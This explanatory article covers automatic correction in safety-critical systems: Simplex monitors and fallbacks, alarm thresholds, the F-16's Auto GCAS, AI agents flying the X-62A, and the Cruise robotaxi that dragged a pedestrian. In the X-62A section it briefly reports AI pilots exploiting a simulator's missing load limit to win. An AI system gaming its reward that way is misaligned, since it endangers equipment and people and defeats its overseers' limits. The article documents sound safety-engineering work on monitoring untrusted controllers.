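# Automatic correction and override in autonomous systems: aircraft, robots, medicine, markets and AI agents

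## What automatic correction involves

Automatic correction is a change that a system makes to its own output or course, without human approval, when it detects that something appears to be wrong. Aircraft, lifts, insulin pumps and stock exchanges all do this. AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions over many steps, usually using a language model, increasingly do it too. The advantage is speed, since many faults cause damage before a person notices them. The drawback is that mistaken corrections also take effect without anyone approving them.

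### Terms

Almost every design includes a monitor and a fallback. The monitor checks whether the system is in, or about to enter, an unsafe state. The fallback is the action or controller that takes over once the monitor triggers. In Auto GCAS, the F-16 fighter's ground-collision system, for example, the fallback is to roll the wings level and pull up hard.

An override is an action by which one controller takes authority from another, which may be a person or a machine. Many automatic corrections are overrides, but some are not. For example, a program that rereads its own draft and fixes a sum corrects itself without taking authority from another controller. Overrides can also be manual, as when a driver using cruise control presses the brake.

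A monitor can err by triggering a correction when nothing is wrong (a false trigger) or by failing to respond to a real fault or threat (a missed fault). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls these errors false alarms and missed detections.

A fault arises from error or breakdown, while a threat comes from someone trying to cause harm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a widely used 2004 glossary by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, instead counts attacks as malicious faults. It points out that an attack usually needs an existing weakness, much as stray radiation needs a gap in the shielding. That is a fair account of causes, but the difference still matters for automatic correction. Unlike a worn sensor, an attacker can find out where the monitor's threshold lies and stay just under it, or set off the correction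 on purpose because the correction is the damage the attacker wants. Breakdown statistics are also a poor guide to how often someone will attack. The safeguard is itself one more thing to attack, which Hobbs and colleagues list among the reasons not to add one lightly.

### The correction loop

A correcting system senses its situation, judges whether something is wrong, chooses a response, acts, checks the result, and then either returns control or stops. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a small wheeled robot that does all of this. The researchers had parcel delivery in mind, so the robot must stay within one metre of its planned path along a pavement. The controller that steers it in the final experiments learned by imitating demonstrations and has not been proved safe.

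At each step, the robot measures how far it is from the path and which way it is facing, and estimates how sharply the path bends. It predicts the state that the learned controller's proposed command would lead to, then checks whether either of two simpler, proven steering controllers could bring it back from there. These two controllers differ in settings such as speed, and the software looks for the one with the fastest guaranteed recovery. If neither could recover the robot, the software blocks the command and hands control to whichever proven controller passed the previous check. That controller can still recover the robot because the bad command has not been carried out.

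While the fallback steers, the software keeps measuring and switches to the faster of the two controllers if it has become usable. The software returns control to the learned controller only when the error has shrunk to well inside a small inner region. Without that margin, the robot could switch rapidly back and forth between controllers at the boundary, a problem engineers call chattering.

The robot stayed within its margin when the researchers injected faults, and the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The safety proof applies to a real machine only to the extent that the proof's equations describe that machine. Predicting one step ahead was enough in a simulation that obeyed those equations, but the researchers had to work out again how far ahead the software should predict for a simulator with messier physics.

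Systems differ most in how the loop ends. Some hand control back as soon as the warning condition clears. Others keep control until a separate condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues list several such conditions: a fixed time has passed, the machine has reached a particular configuration, or a human operator has looked at the problem and released the system.

Software can recover from some errors in ways that a moving machine can't. A database can roll back to a state saved before the error, but a robot can't undo the last ten metres it drove and has to find a new safe state. A system with spare parts can also outvote a faulty one. Avižienis and colleagues warn that this method can hide a gradual loss of the spares until the loss is fatal. A person or program therefore has to count how often the correction has fired.

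### The Simplex architecture

The robot's design uses the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In Simplex, a monitor checks a capable but untrusted controller, and a switch can transfer control to a trusted fallback that operates safely. Simplex is one form of run-time assurance, in which a trusted monitor and fallback keep an untrusted controller within safe bounds during operation.

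Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses list sorting as a simple example. In this example, engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list within a time limit, through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering any item. One quick pass then checks whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if time runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The final result is always correct, whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person took the fast program's place.

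It is easy to check that a list has been sorted, but hard to check that a steering command is correct. Sha's method therefore checks only whether the command would leave the system in a state that the fallback can handle. It rejects any command that might not, and accepts all others. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the older 747. While the sophisticated controller flies, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

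The monitor therefore has to compute the last state from which the fallback still works. Hobbs and colleagues picture a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. A monitor that looks for crashes finds nothing wrong, because the car has not crashed yet, but no fallback can save it. Even with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, the car would have needed about 125 metres to stop. The position of the last safe state depends on the fallback, so better brakes move it closer to the wall.

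Sha names three conditions for the guarantee: faults in the untrusted part must not be able to corrupt the trusted part, the trusted part must run on time, and it must work correctly under every fault that the designers assumed. The third condition does not cover faults that the designers failed to anticipate.

When nobody can prove a fallback safe in advance, a system can check each fallback plan at the moment of use, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. An unproven planner proposes a complete escape sequence that begins with the untrusted controller's next command, and a checker simulates it. If the sequence is safe, the checker stores it and lets the command through. If it is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the system follows the last stored plan. Mehmood and colleagues proved that this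 keeps the system safe as long as it starts with one safe plan and the checker accepts only safe ones. In a simulation of F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks caused a collision when they flew unchecked but not when the checker was in place. The safety proof also covers a checker that rejects every plan, which would keep the system from ever doing its job, so they proved a separate theorem about when the untrusted controller keeps control.

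The architecture appeals to people who want to put large AI models into machines because nobody has to prove the model correct. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe it as separating capability from authority. The model may propose anything, but its proposals take effect only while the monitor's conditions hold. They also concede that some safety properties depend on hidden physical states or future events, which no monitor can observe while the system runs.

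### Switching and filtering

Plain Simplex gives full control to either the untrusted controller or the fallback. A filter instead checks each command, passing safe ones through unchanged and replacing an unsafe one with the nearest command that keeps the system safe. In symbols, it picks the command *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*_des‖², where *u*_des is the untrusted controller's command, subject to a constraint that keeps the system inside its recoverable region.

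The example of the car and the wall can be used to compare a filter with a switch numerically. In suitable units, the car's maximum acceleration and maximum braking rate are both 1. From speed *v* it needs a distance of *v*²/2 to stop, so at distance *d* from the wall it can still stop in time as long as *h* = 2*d* − *v*² is not negative. A simple filter lets *h* shrink at a rate no greater than its current value, which limits acceleration to at most *h*/(2*v*) − 1. Suppose the untrusted controller always demands full acceleration and the car is moving at speed 1. At distance 2, the filter reduces the acceleration to 0.5. At distance 1, it brakes at 0.5, and at distance 0.5, the last point from which the car can stop, it brakes at full strength. A switch would allow full acceleration at the first two distances, then brake at full strength just before the third.

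Filtering is probably better for passengers than switching. Hobbs and colleagues say it removes the chatter that switching produces, while Jäger and colleagues say it can cause chatter, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off. These claims conflict less than they seem to, since filtering is smooth in the mathematical model and the fluctuations occur in real hardware. Jäger and colleagues' more serious objection is that a filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and for some machines the solver may finish late or find no answer. Switching requires less computation, but it takes over too early and too often if engineers underestimate what the fallback can recover from.

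To replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, a filter also needs commands that come in degrees, such as throttle settings. A command to delete a file has no nearest safe version, so if it is unsafe, the filter can only refuse it.

### When to intervene

The evidence from a monitor usually makes a fault more or less probable rather than certain, so designers must decide how probable a fault should be before the system acts.

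Let *p* be the probability of a real fault, given everything the monitor has measured. Let C_false be the harm of a needless correction. Let C_avoided be the net harm that a needed correction prevents, meaning the harm of leaving the fault alone minus whatever harm is left, or added, once the fallback has acted. Acting gains C_avoided with probability *p* and costs C_false with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth acting when

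*p* × C_avoided > (1 − *p*) × C_false,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_avoided).

If a needed correction prevents as much harm as a needless one causes, the system should act when a fault is more likely than not. If it prevents 99 times as much, the system should act whenever the probability of a fault is above 1%. Lift doors are close to the second case. Hobbs and colleagues note that a false alarm there is tolerable because there are nearly always stairs, but failing to detect a person in the doorway is not.

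C_avoided is a net figure, the harm an untreated fault would do minus the harm that remains under the fallback. Suppose an untreated fault does 100 units of harm, a needless correction does 20, and the fallback cuts the 100 to 40. Then C_avoided is 60 and the threshold is 20/80, or 25%. If the same fallback is used in a situation it handles badly, so that 90 units of harm remain, C_avoided drops to 10 and the threshold rises to 20/30, or 67%. If the fallback would do more harm than the fault, C_avoided is negative and using it is a mistake even when the fault is certain.

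The rule compares only acting now with not acting, and leaves out asking a person, making a smaller correction or waiting for more evidence. Waiting has a drawback too, because C_avoided shrinks as the car nears the wall. C_false and C_avoided are also hard to measure. Part of C_false doesn't show up in any single incident, because false alarms gradually reduce operators' confidence in the safeguard, and they may then switch it off.

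### Why most alarms can be false

Applying the rule requires *p*, which people tend to guess much too high. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is faulty. A monitor has 99% sensitivity, meaning it detects 99 of every 100 faulty decisions, and 99% specificity, meaning it raises no alarm on 99 of every 100 sound ones.

Suppose 100 in a million decisions are faulty, and a monitor catches 99% of the faulty decisions but also triggers on 1% of the sound ones. It would catch 99 faulty decisions and trigger falsely on 9,999 of the 999,900 sound ones. Only about 1% of its 10,098 interventions would respond to a faulty decision.

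Under the threshold rule, acting on such an alarm is still right when a needed correction prevents more than 101 times the harm that a needless one causes (9,999 divided by 99). Lift doors may well meet that condition, but it is hard to meet when the correction can itself injure someone.

Better sensitivity hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught every fault would be wrong 99 of every 100 times it triggered. Raising the specificity to 99.99% cuts the false triggers to about 100, so roughly half of the interventions are warranted. Requiring two monitors of the original quality to agree works about as well, though the pair misses two faults in 100 instead of one. But that calculation assumes that the two monitors make their mistakes independently, and a second camera adds nothing if the same glare blinds both.

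### Candidate requirements

Automatic correction seems to have five requirements. They come from reasoning about designs, and only the record of working systems can show whether each is necessary and whether all five are enough.

1. Independent sensing. The monitor needs information that does not pass through the same sensor, software or assumption as the thing it checks. Otherwise a common-cause failure, one that disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once, can take out both. Duplicates are not enough: Avižienis and colleagues observe that identical copies protect against parts that wear out separately, while a lasting design mistake sits in every copy and calls for a different design.

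2. A fallback that is safe in the state actually reached. Stopping at the roadside suits a car, and flying in circles suits an aeroplane, which cannot stop. Even a good fallback has conditions under which it fails, so the monitor has to check those conditions at the moment of handover.

3. An authority limit, that is, a bound on how large, how long or how irreversible a correction may be. It caps the harm of a false trigger, which matters if most triggers are false. A limit that is too tight will also cut short the corrections that were needed.

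4. A check that the correction worked. When engineers repair a system during development, they test it again to make sure that the repair has broken nothing else. A system that repairs itself in operation has the same need and far less time. If it skips the check, it may repeat a failing correction or hand control back to a controller that is still broken.

5. A safe response when diagnosis fails. Sometimes the evidence shows that something is wrong and not what, and sometimes the monitor's own inputs have gone stale. Zheng and colleagues want components to report "unknown" in such cases instead of passing on a guess. The system still has to do something with that report. Carrying on, stopping and calling for a person are all actions with risks of their own, and the designers have to choose among them before the day comes.

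## Fighter aircraft that take control to avoid the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and hands it back to the pilot. It deals with crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot has passed out, lost track of which way is up or concentrated on a target for too long. Aviators call this controlled flight into terrain. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports 34 such F-16 crashes in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

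### Why warnings failed

Before Auto GCAS entered service in 2014, engineers had fitted six different warning systems to the F-16. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. The warnings also tended to come too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. Each system had a monitor, but its only fallback was the pilot, who had usually already failed to avoid the danger.

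The Air Force could have had an automatic system much sooner. Shapiro recounts in *Point of Recovery* that one was working by the early 1990s, but that the service halted the programme because of a misleading analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, noticed that the analysis had counted crashes without dividing them by hours flown. When he included the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

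### Waiting until the last moment

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. The jet's position on that map comes from GPS and inertial navigation, which tracks position from the aircraft's own movements. The software reduces the ground ahead to a profile of its highest points and continuously calculates the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now. When that path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until the jet is clear of the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

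The software has to check the recovery path because height alone is a poor guide to danger. If the pull-up is roughly a circular arc, the height it uses is

(*v*²/*a*) × (1 − cos γ),

where *v* is the speed, *a* is the acceleration that bends the path upwards and γ is the dive angle. At 800 feet per second, with *a* at about 4 g once gravity has taken its share, *v*²/*a* is about 5,000 feet. Pulling out of a 10-degree dive then uses about 75 feet, while a 60-degree dive uses about 2,500, not counting the time needed to roll upright. An alarm set at 2,500 feet would go off constantly in low-level flight, and one set at 75 feet would be useless in a steep dive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-22 programme nevertheless combined the automatic recovery with a preset altitude. That is simpler, but it makes sense only if the pilots have little need to fly low.

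To decide how long the software should wait, Burns's team asked pilots to fly towards the ground from many angles. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team set Auto GCAS to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, which is too late for an unaided pilot but not for the autopilot. A pilot who was awake and aware of the ground would almost always have pulled up by then, so waiting this long avoids most false triggers. But it also means the first recovery has to work, with little room for error in the map, the jet's position or the predicted path.

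The pilot keeps some control during the recovery. Fabara reports that the pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time, although *NASA collision avoidance system saves unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Kamlet, 2016) describes the system as locking the controls. The first pilot the system saved pulled back on the stick during the recovery, and reached 7 g instead of 5. A disoriented pilot can also start an automatic recovery manually.

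### Why preventing collisions comes last

Shapiro lists three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". The first means that the system must not make the jet lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. The second requires it to leave pilots alone during low-level missions, ground attacks, air combat and close formation flying.

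This order of priorities reflects how rarely F-16s are about to crash. In an ordinary hour of flying, a harmful activation endangers a pilot who was safe, whereas a missed activation leaves a pilot in a danger that already existed. Avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions because pilots annoyed by the system may switch it off, and then it can't prevent any.

Engineers call an unwanted activation a nuisance. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) applies the word to interventions that are unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive, so the term covers more than false triggers. For example, a recovery that starts three seconds too early is a nuisance even if the pilot was going to crash.

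The ranking assumes that a missed activation leaves pilots no worse off than they would be without the system, which is true only if they fly as carefully with it as without it. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises field research in which most pilots trusted Auto GCAS, and a comparison in which novices and experienced pilots trusted it about equally. The comparison also raised the possibility that novices would become complacent. This is a reason to train pilots as if the system were absent, though it is not evidence of extra crashes.

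Shapiro reports that tests ending in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Test pilots chose the dives and were awake for them, so the recoveries were not quite a fair sample of real emergencies. If they had been, the failure rate would very probably be below 1 in 550. Engineers later adjusted the path predictions and altitude buffers to protect pilots in more situations and reduce nuisance activations. Mark Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, told Kamlet that fighter pilots had resisted the system at first but changed their minds within weeks of its introduction.

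### The 2016 rescue

In May 2016 a student from an allied air force was practising air combat over Arizona. He was turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots when the force drained the blood from his brain and he passed out. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet then fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit voice warned him of his altitude just above 11,000 feet and told him to pull up at around 8,000. His instructor radioed him to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled up.

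Kamlet adds that the jet had rolled to about 135 degrees, partly upside down, with its engine at full afterburner, and had reached Mach 1.12. It recovered about 3,000 feet above the ground, higher than usual, because the software had calculated that a jet at full thrust with no help from its pilot would need more height. The student woke during the recovery and cut the throttle.

These accounts do not give a dive angle, but their other figures imply a steep one. The jet lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds, an average of more than 900 feet per second. Its top speed, Mach 1.12, is roughly 1,250 feet per second at those altitudes, so it must have been descending at 45 degrees or more for part of the fall.

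### The record and its gaps

Auto GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to the official count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Lockheed Martin helped to develop the system, and its *Auto GCAS* gives only slightly higher figures of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In 2012 Fabara reported a forecast that the system would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the rest of the F-16's service life, so it has already saved more people than expected. The counts are good evidence that Auto GCAS saves lives, but neither comes with the number of nuisance activations or of crashes in jets that carried the system, so they can't be used to work out its failure rate.

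The laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind, which cause 75% of F-16 fatalities. It cannot avoid an obstacle that is missing from its map, and pulling up will not save a jet that lacks the speed to climb. Auto GCAS also does not detect other aircraft, although Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes 24% of the F-16's operational losses to mid-air collisions.

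### AI pilots in the X-62A

Hobbs and colleagues treat Auto GCAS as run-time assurance, specifically a Simplex design in which the untrusted controller is the human pilot. In principle, the same protection could apply to an AI pilot. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has tried something similar with the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft.

According to The Air Current, the X-62A's main safeguard dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands it to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still seem to get worse for a moment after a trip, then slowly improve. The school left this safeguard unchanged when it installed AI, and Gray said that every test flight had therefore been no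 riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

Test planning can also keep an experimental controller away from danger. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out precautions for tests in which a neural network flies an aircraft, possibly the X-62A, near another aircraft. The flights would take place in clear weather, after rehearsal in simulation, and within an altitude band that rules out hitting the ground. The safety pilots would have extra space to recover.

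AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, making 12 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. The agents came from the Air Force Research Laboratory and from Air Combat Evolution, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. In September 2023, an AI agent flew practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Officials have not revealed who won. DefenseScoop (2024) counts 21 Air Combat Evolution flights by that month, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* counts 21 before the dogfights began.

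Kohler reports that the safety pilots never used their switch to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, said that pilots had not needed to take control during the earlier flights either. According to the U.S. Air Force, neither Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls when Kendall later rode in the jet.

These statements cover interventions by people but omit the number of automatic safety trips, which can also disconnect the AI. That number would be better evidence of how well the AI stayed within its limits. The sample is also small. Even if pilots had a 13% chance of needing to take over on each flight, they would get through all 21 flights without doing so about one time in 20. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code along the way, so the flights did not all test the same software.

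Hefron said that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but that the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added one before live flights. A program trained to win is rewarded for any manoeuvre that the simulation allows, including one that would break a real jet. Officials also told Defense One (*An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024) that gaps remained between simulated and real flight, and that the AI sometimes did not behave as they expected a human to.

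James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, gave another reason for strong safeguards. He told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that a learned program could respond to the same request in two completely different ways.

### A gentler way to enforce limits

A safety trip takes the experimental controller out of action completely. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested software on the X-62A that reduces the pilot's authority gradually instead. It blends the pilot's command with the command of a fallback, which is a level 180-degree turn:

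command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command.

The weight λ equals e^(−β*h*), where *h* measures how much margin the jet would have left if the fallback took over now, and β sets how sharply the software steps in. Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally, but it rises to 1 at the limit, where *h* is 0 and the fallback has full control. With λ at 0.5, the software commands 3 g if the pilot commands 4 g and the fallback commands 2 g. Unlike many filters, the software does not have to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

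The researchers flew 14 test scenarios in September 2024, with a human pilot trying to break limits on g-force, altitude and airspace. They report success in all 14, although g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. They had enforced that limit only on the command, and the real jet's response was more complex than their model's. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed up and down as λ fluctuated. More aggressive blending would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control.

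The software enforced only the limits its designers had included, and in some tests the jet also lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding further limits, such as one on pitch angle, to prevent this.

### The programme in 2026

AI agents now fly the X-62A on a wider range of tasks. The Aviationist (2026) describes missile-evasion tests, for which Lockheed Martin trained an agent in hours on billions of simulated missions. The tests included software that checks whether an agent performs in real flight as it did in simulation.

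In April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that, in a parallel campaign, the school tested an outside developer's agent and stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users set. The next stage of the X-62's upgrade will add radar.

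In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. Valpiani, by then a programme manager at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

### Does the success carry over?

Gray has claimed that every lesson from the X-62A "applies to every task you could give to an autonomous system". This is plausible for test methods. Limits on speed, load and altitude can protect a jet whatever its pilot is trying to do. But it would be a mistake to expect other autonomous systems to match the safety record of Auto GCAS, because its problem is unusually easy. The terrain is fixed and mapped, and the same manoeuvre works in nearly every dive.

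Mid-air collisions proved much harder to prevent than the ground collisions Auto GCAS was built for. Pulling up might steer a jet into another aircraft, so the new system had to choose among nine manoeuvres, Burns told Air & Space Forces Magazine. The two jets also had to exchange data and agree on a manoeuvre, using pods that F-16s often carry in training. An enemy aircraft would not cooperate. Engineers then had to combine the two systems so that avoiding one kind of collision would not cause the other.

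In open-ended tasks, what counts as a hazard may be unclear. Software can use physics to calculate the last moment at which a jet can pull out of a dive, but no similar calculation gives the last moment to reverse a bad decision about which aircraft to intercept. A jet can stay within every flight limit while the AI pursues the wrong target. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the X-62A had not yet flown with real sensors, uncooperative opponents or missions beyond air combat. The 2026 intercepts used real sensors, but a planned intercept of a T-38 is still very different from a battle.

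Auto GCAS could also work less well at its original task if an AI replaced the human pilot. The system rarely intervenes needlessly because people are reluctant to get within 1.5 seconds of the ground. An AI without that reluctance might routinely fly closer and trigger recoveries. Designers would then have to train the AI to keep a similar distance or accept far more interventions.

The X-62A's last safeguard is a trained test pilot who watches for trouble and can take over at once. The Air Force intends to use what it learns to build collaborative combat aircraft, drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Those drones will have nobody on board to take the controls when a safety system trips, so their automatic fallback will have to keep them flying safely.

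## A robotaxi whose safety manoeuvre dragged a pedestrian

Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody on board to take the controls, so when something goes wrong the software has to choose a fallback. Usually it stops, moves out of the way or waits for advice from remote staff. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian and stopped, then began to pull over while she was still underneath. Cruise had programmed the pullover as a safety measure.

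### The crash, second by second

At 9:29 pm the robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane, beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and knocked her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

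Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. Philip Koopman, who works on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from their reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crossing. The robotaxi is moving at 5.5 mph. |
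| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has sped up to 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software stops tracking her reliably. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. It is doing 18.4 mph. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph. |
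| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. The software registers a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement. |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a fault response, which slows the car gradually. |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest with a tyre on her legs. |

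The car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

### What failed

Exponent calculated that braking the moment the pedestrian entered the lane would have prevented any contact. Under hard braking on a dry road (0.8 g), a car travelling at 18.4 mph stops in about 14 feet, so the software had roughly a quarter of a second to command the brakes. It took half a second, and the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

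The robotaxi braked late partly because its software did not anticipate the danger. It was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the impact their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software did not account for possible collisions between other road users, so it did not allow for where she might go next. Then it lost track of her. It still braked for the unidentified object in its lane, treating it as a possible person.

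The car's perception remained poor after the impact. Its body blocked its laser sensors' view of the ground close by. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) infers that the software's training data had not included legs sticking out from under a car. Exponent found no hardware or software breakdown, so a monitor that checked only for breakdowns would not have detected a problem.

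The software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. Its collision detector relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the software had already lost track of the woman. The detector therefore depended on the same system whose failure it needed to catch, so the gap in tracking also caused the wrong classification.

Cruise had programmed the car to stay where it was after some collisions but to pull over after a side impact. This rule was risky even when the car correctly identified a side impact, because that kind of collision can also leave somebody beside or under the car. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been reacting to complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic. In this case, pulling over would achieve almost nothing because the car was already in the outermost lane. Cruise says the software didn't recognise this because of an error in the car's map.

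The last failure was that the software did not wait for human help. It sent a request to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona, but started the pullover a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone could reply. Staff connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact. They could see that a pedestrian had landed on the bonnet and could hear the bumps, but the car was already moving. A pause of even ten seconds might have prevented the drag.

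A monitor for wheel slip, which plays no part in detecting pedestrians, ended the drag. Without it, the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet. The monitor also misclassified the resistance from her body as a problem with the car's movement, but its fallback was to stop the car, which was right in either case. The fault response was slow, coming two seconds after the wheel spin, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

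The car also automatically sent the remote centre a three-second video, which showed the collision but not the pullover. The investigators found no conclusive evidence that Cruise's own employees knew about the drag before early the next morning, although contractors had reason to suspect it much sooner. When a recording shows the reason for a correction but not its result, it is hard to discover that the correction went wrong.

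### Minimal risk condition

The pullover was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, in which the engineering body SAE International defines levels of driving automation.

Koopman points out that the risk need not be minimal, and that safety is outside J3016's stated scope. The definition covers the car's final state, but little about where it stops or what it does to get there. Cruise's robotaxi had already stopped once before it pulled over. Moving again made sense only if the new position reduced the risk by more than the move added. The second stop was stable, but it left a tyre on the woman's legs.

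Unlike a jet with Auto GCAS, a car has no single manoeuvre that is nearly always safe. Staying still avoids dragging a person trapped underneath, but it is dangerous on a fast road.

### Who caused the crash

Cruise said that a hit-and-run driver launched the woman into the path of its car, which "unavoidably struck her". Quinn Emanuel's report likewise says that the accident would not have happened if not for the Nissan's driver.

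Koopman calls that "narrowly true". Other people's mistakes are a normal part of driving, and a robotaxi has to cope with most of them. The woman could have ended up in front of the robotaxi even if the Nissan had not hit her, for instance if she had seen it coming and run back to the pavement. California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crossing, but the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane. The software had predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

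Cruise's word "unavoidably" is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation about braking. In Cruise's defence, no human driver could have braked at the instant she entered the lane. But a driver who saw the Nissan hit her just before that, took a second and a half to react and then braked at 0.7 g would have stopped about 20 feet short of where the robotaxi struck her. Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved.

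The argument about the Nissan is even weaker when applied to the dragging, because the other driver's actions explain how the pedestrian came to be in front of the robotaxi but not why it drove on after stopping. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before moving.

Nearly all the public evidence comes from investigators paid by Cruise. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel had both Cruise and General Motors as clients, and that its report includes none of General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman had to work from the same reports, parts of which Cruise had redacted. This calls for caution about anything that excuses the company, but it makes the findings against Cruise more believable, since the investigators had no obvious motive to invent them.

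### What the recall changed

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because the company had not told officials about the dragging when it met them. On 7 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary of the investigation by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, quotes Cruise's description of the defect: after certain collisions, including one with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car, the collision detector could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise said a car with the new software would have stayed still on 2 October.

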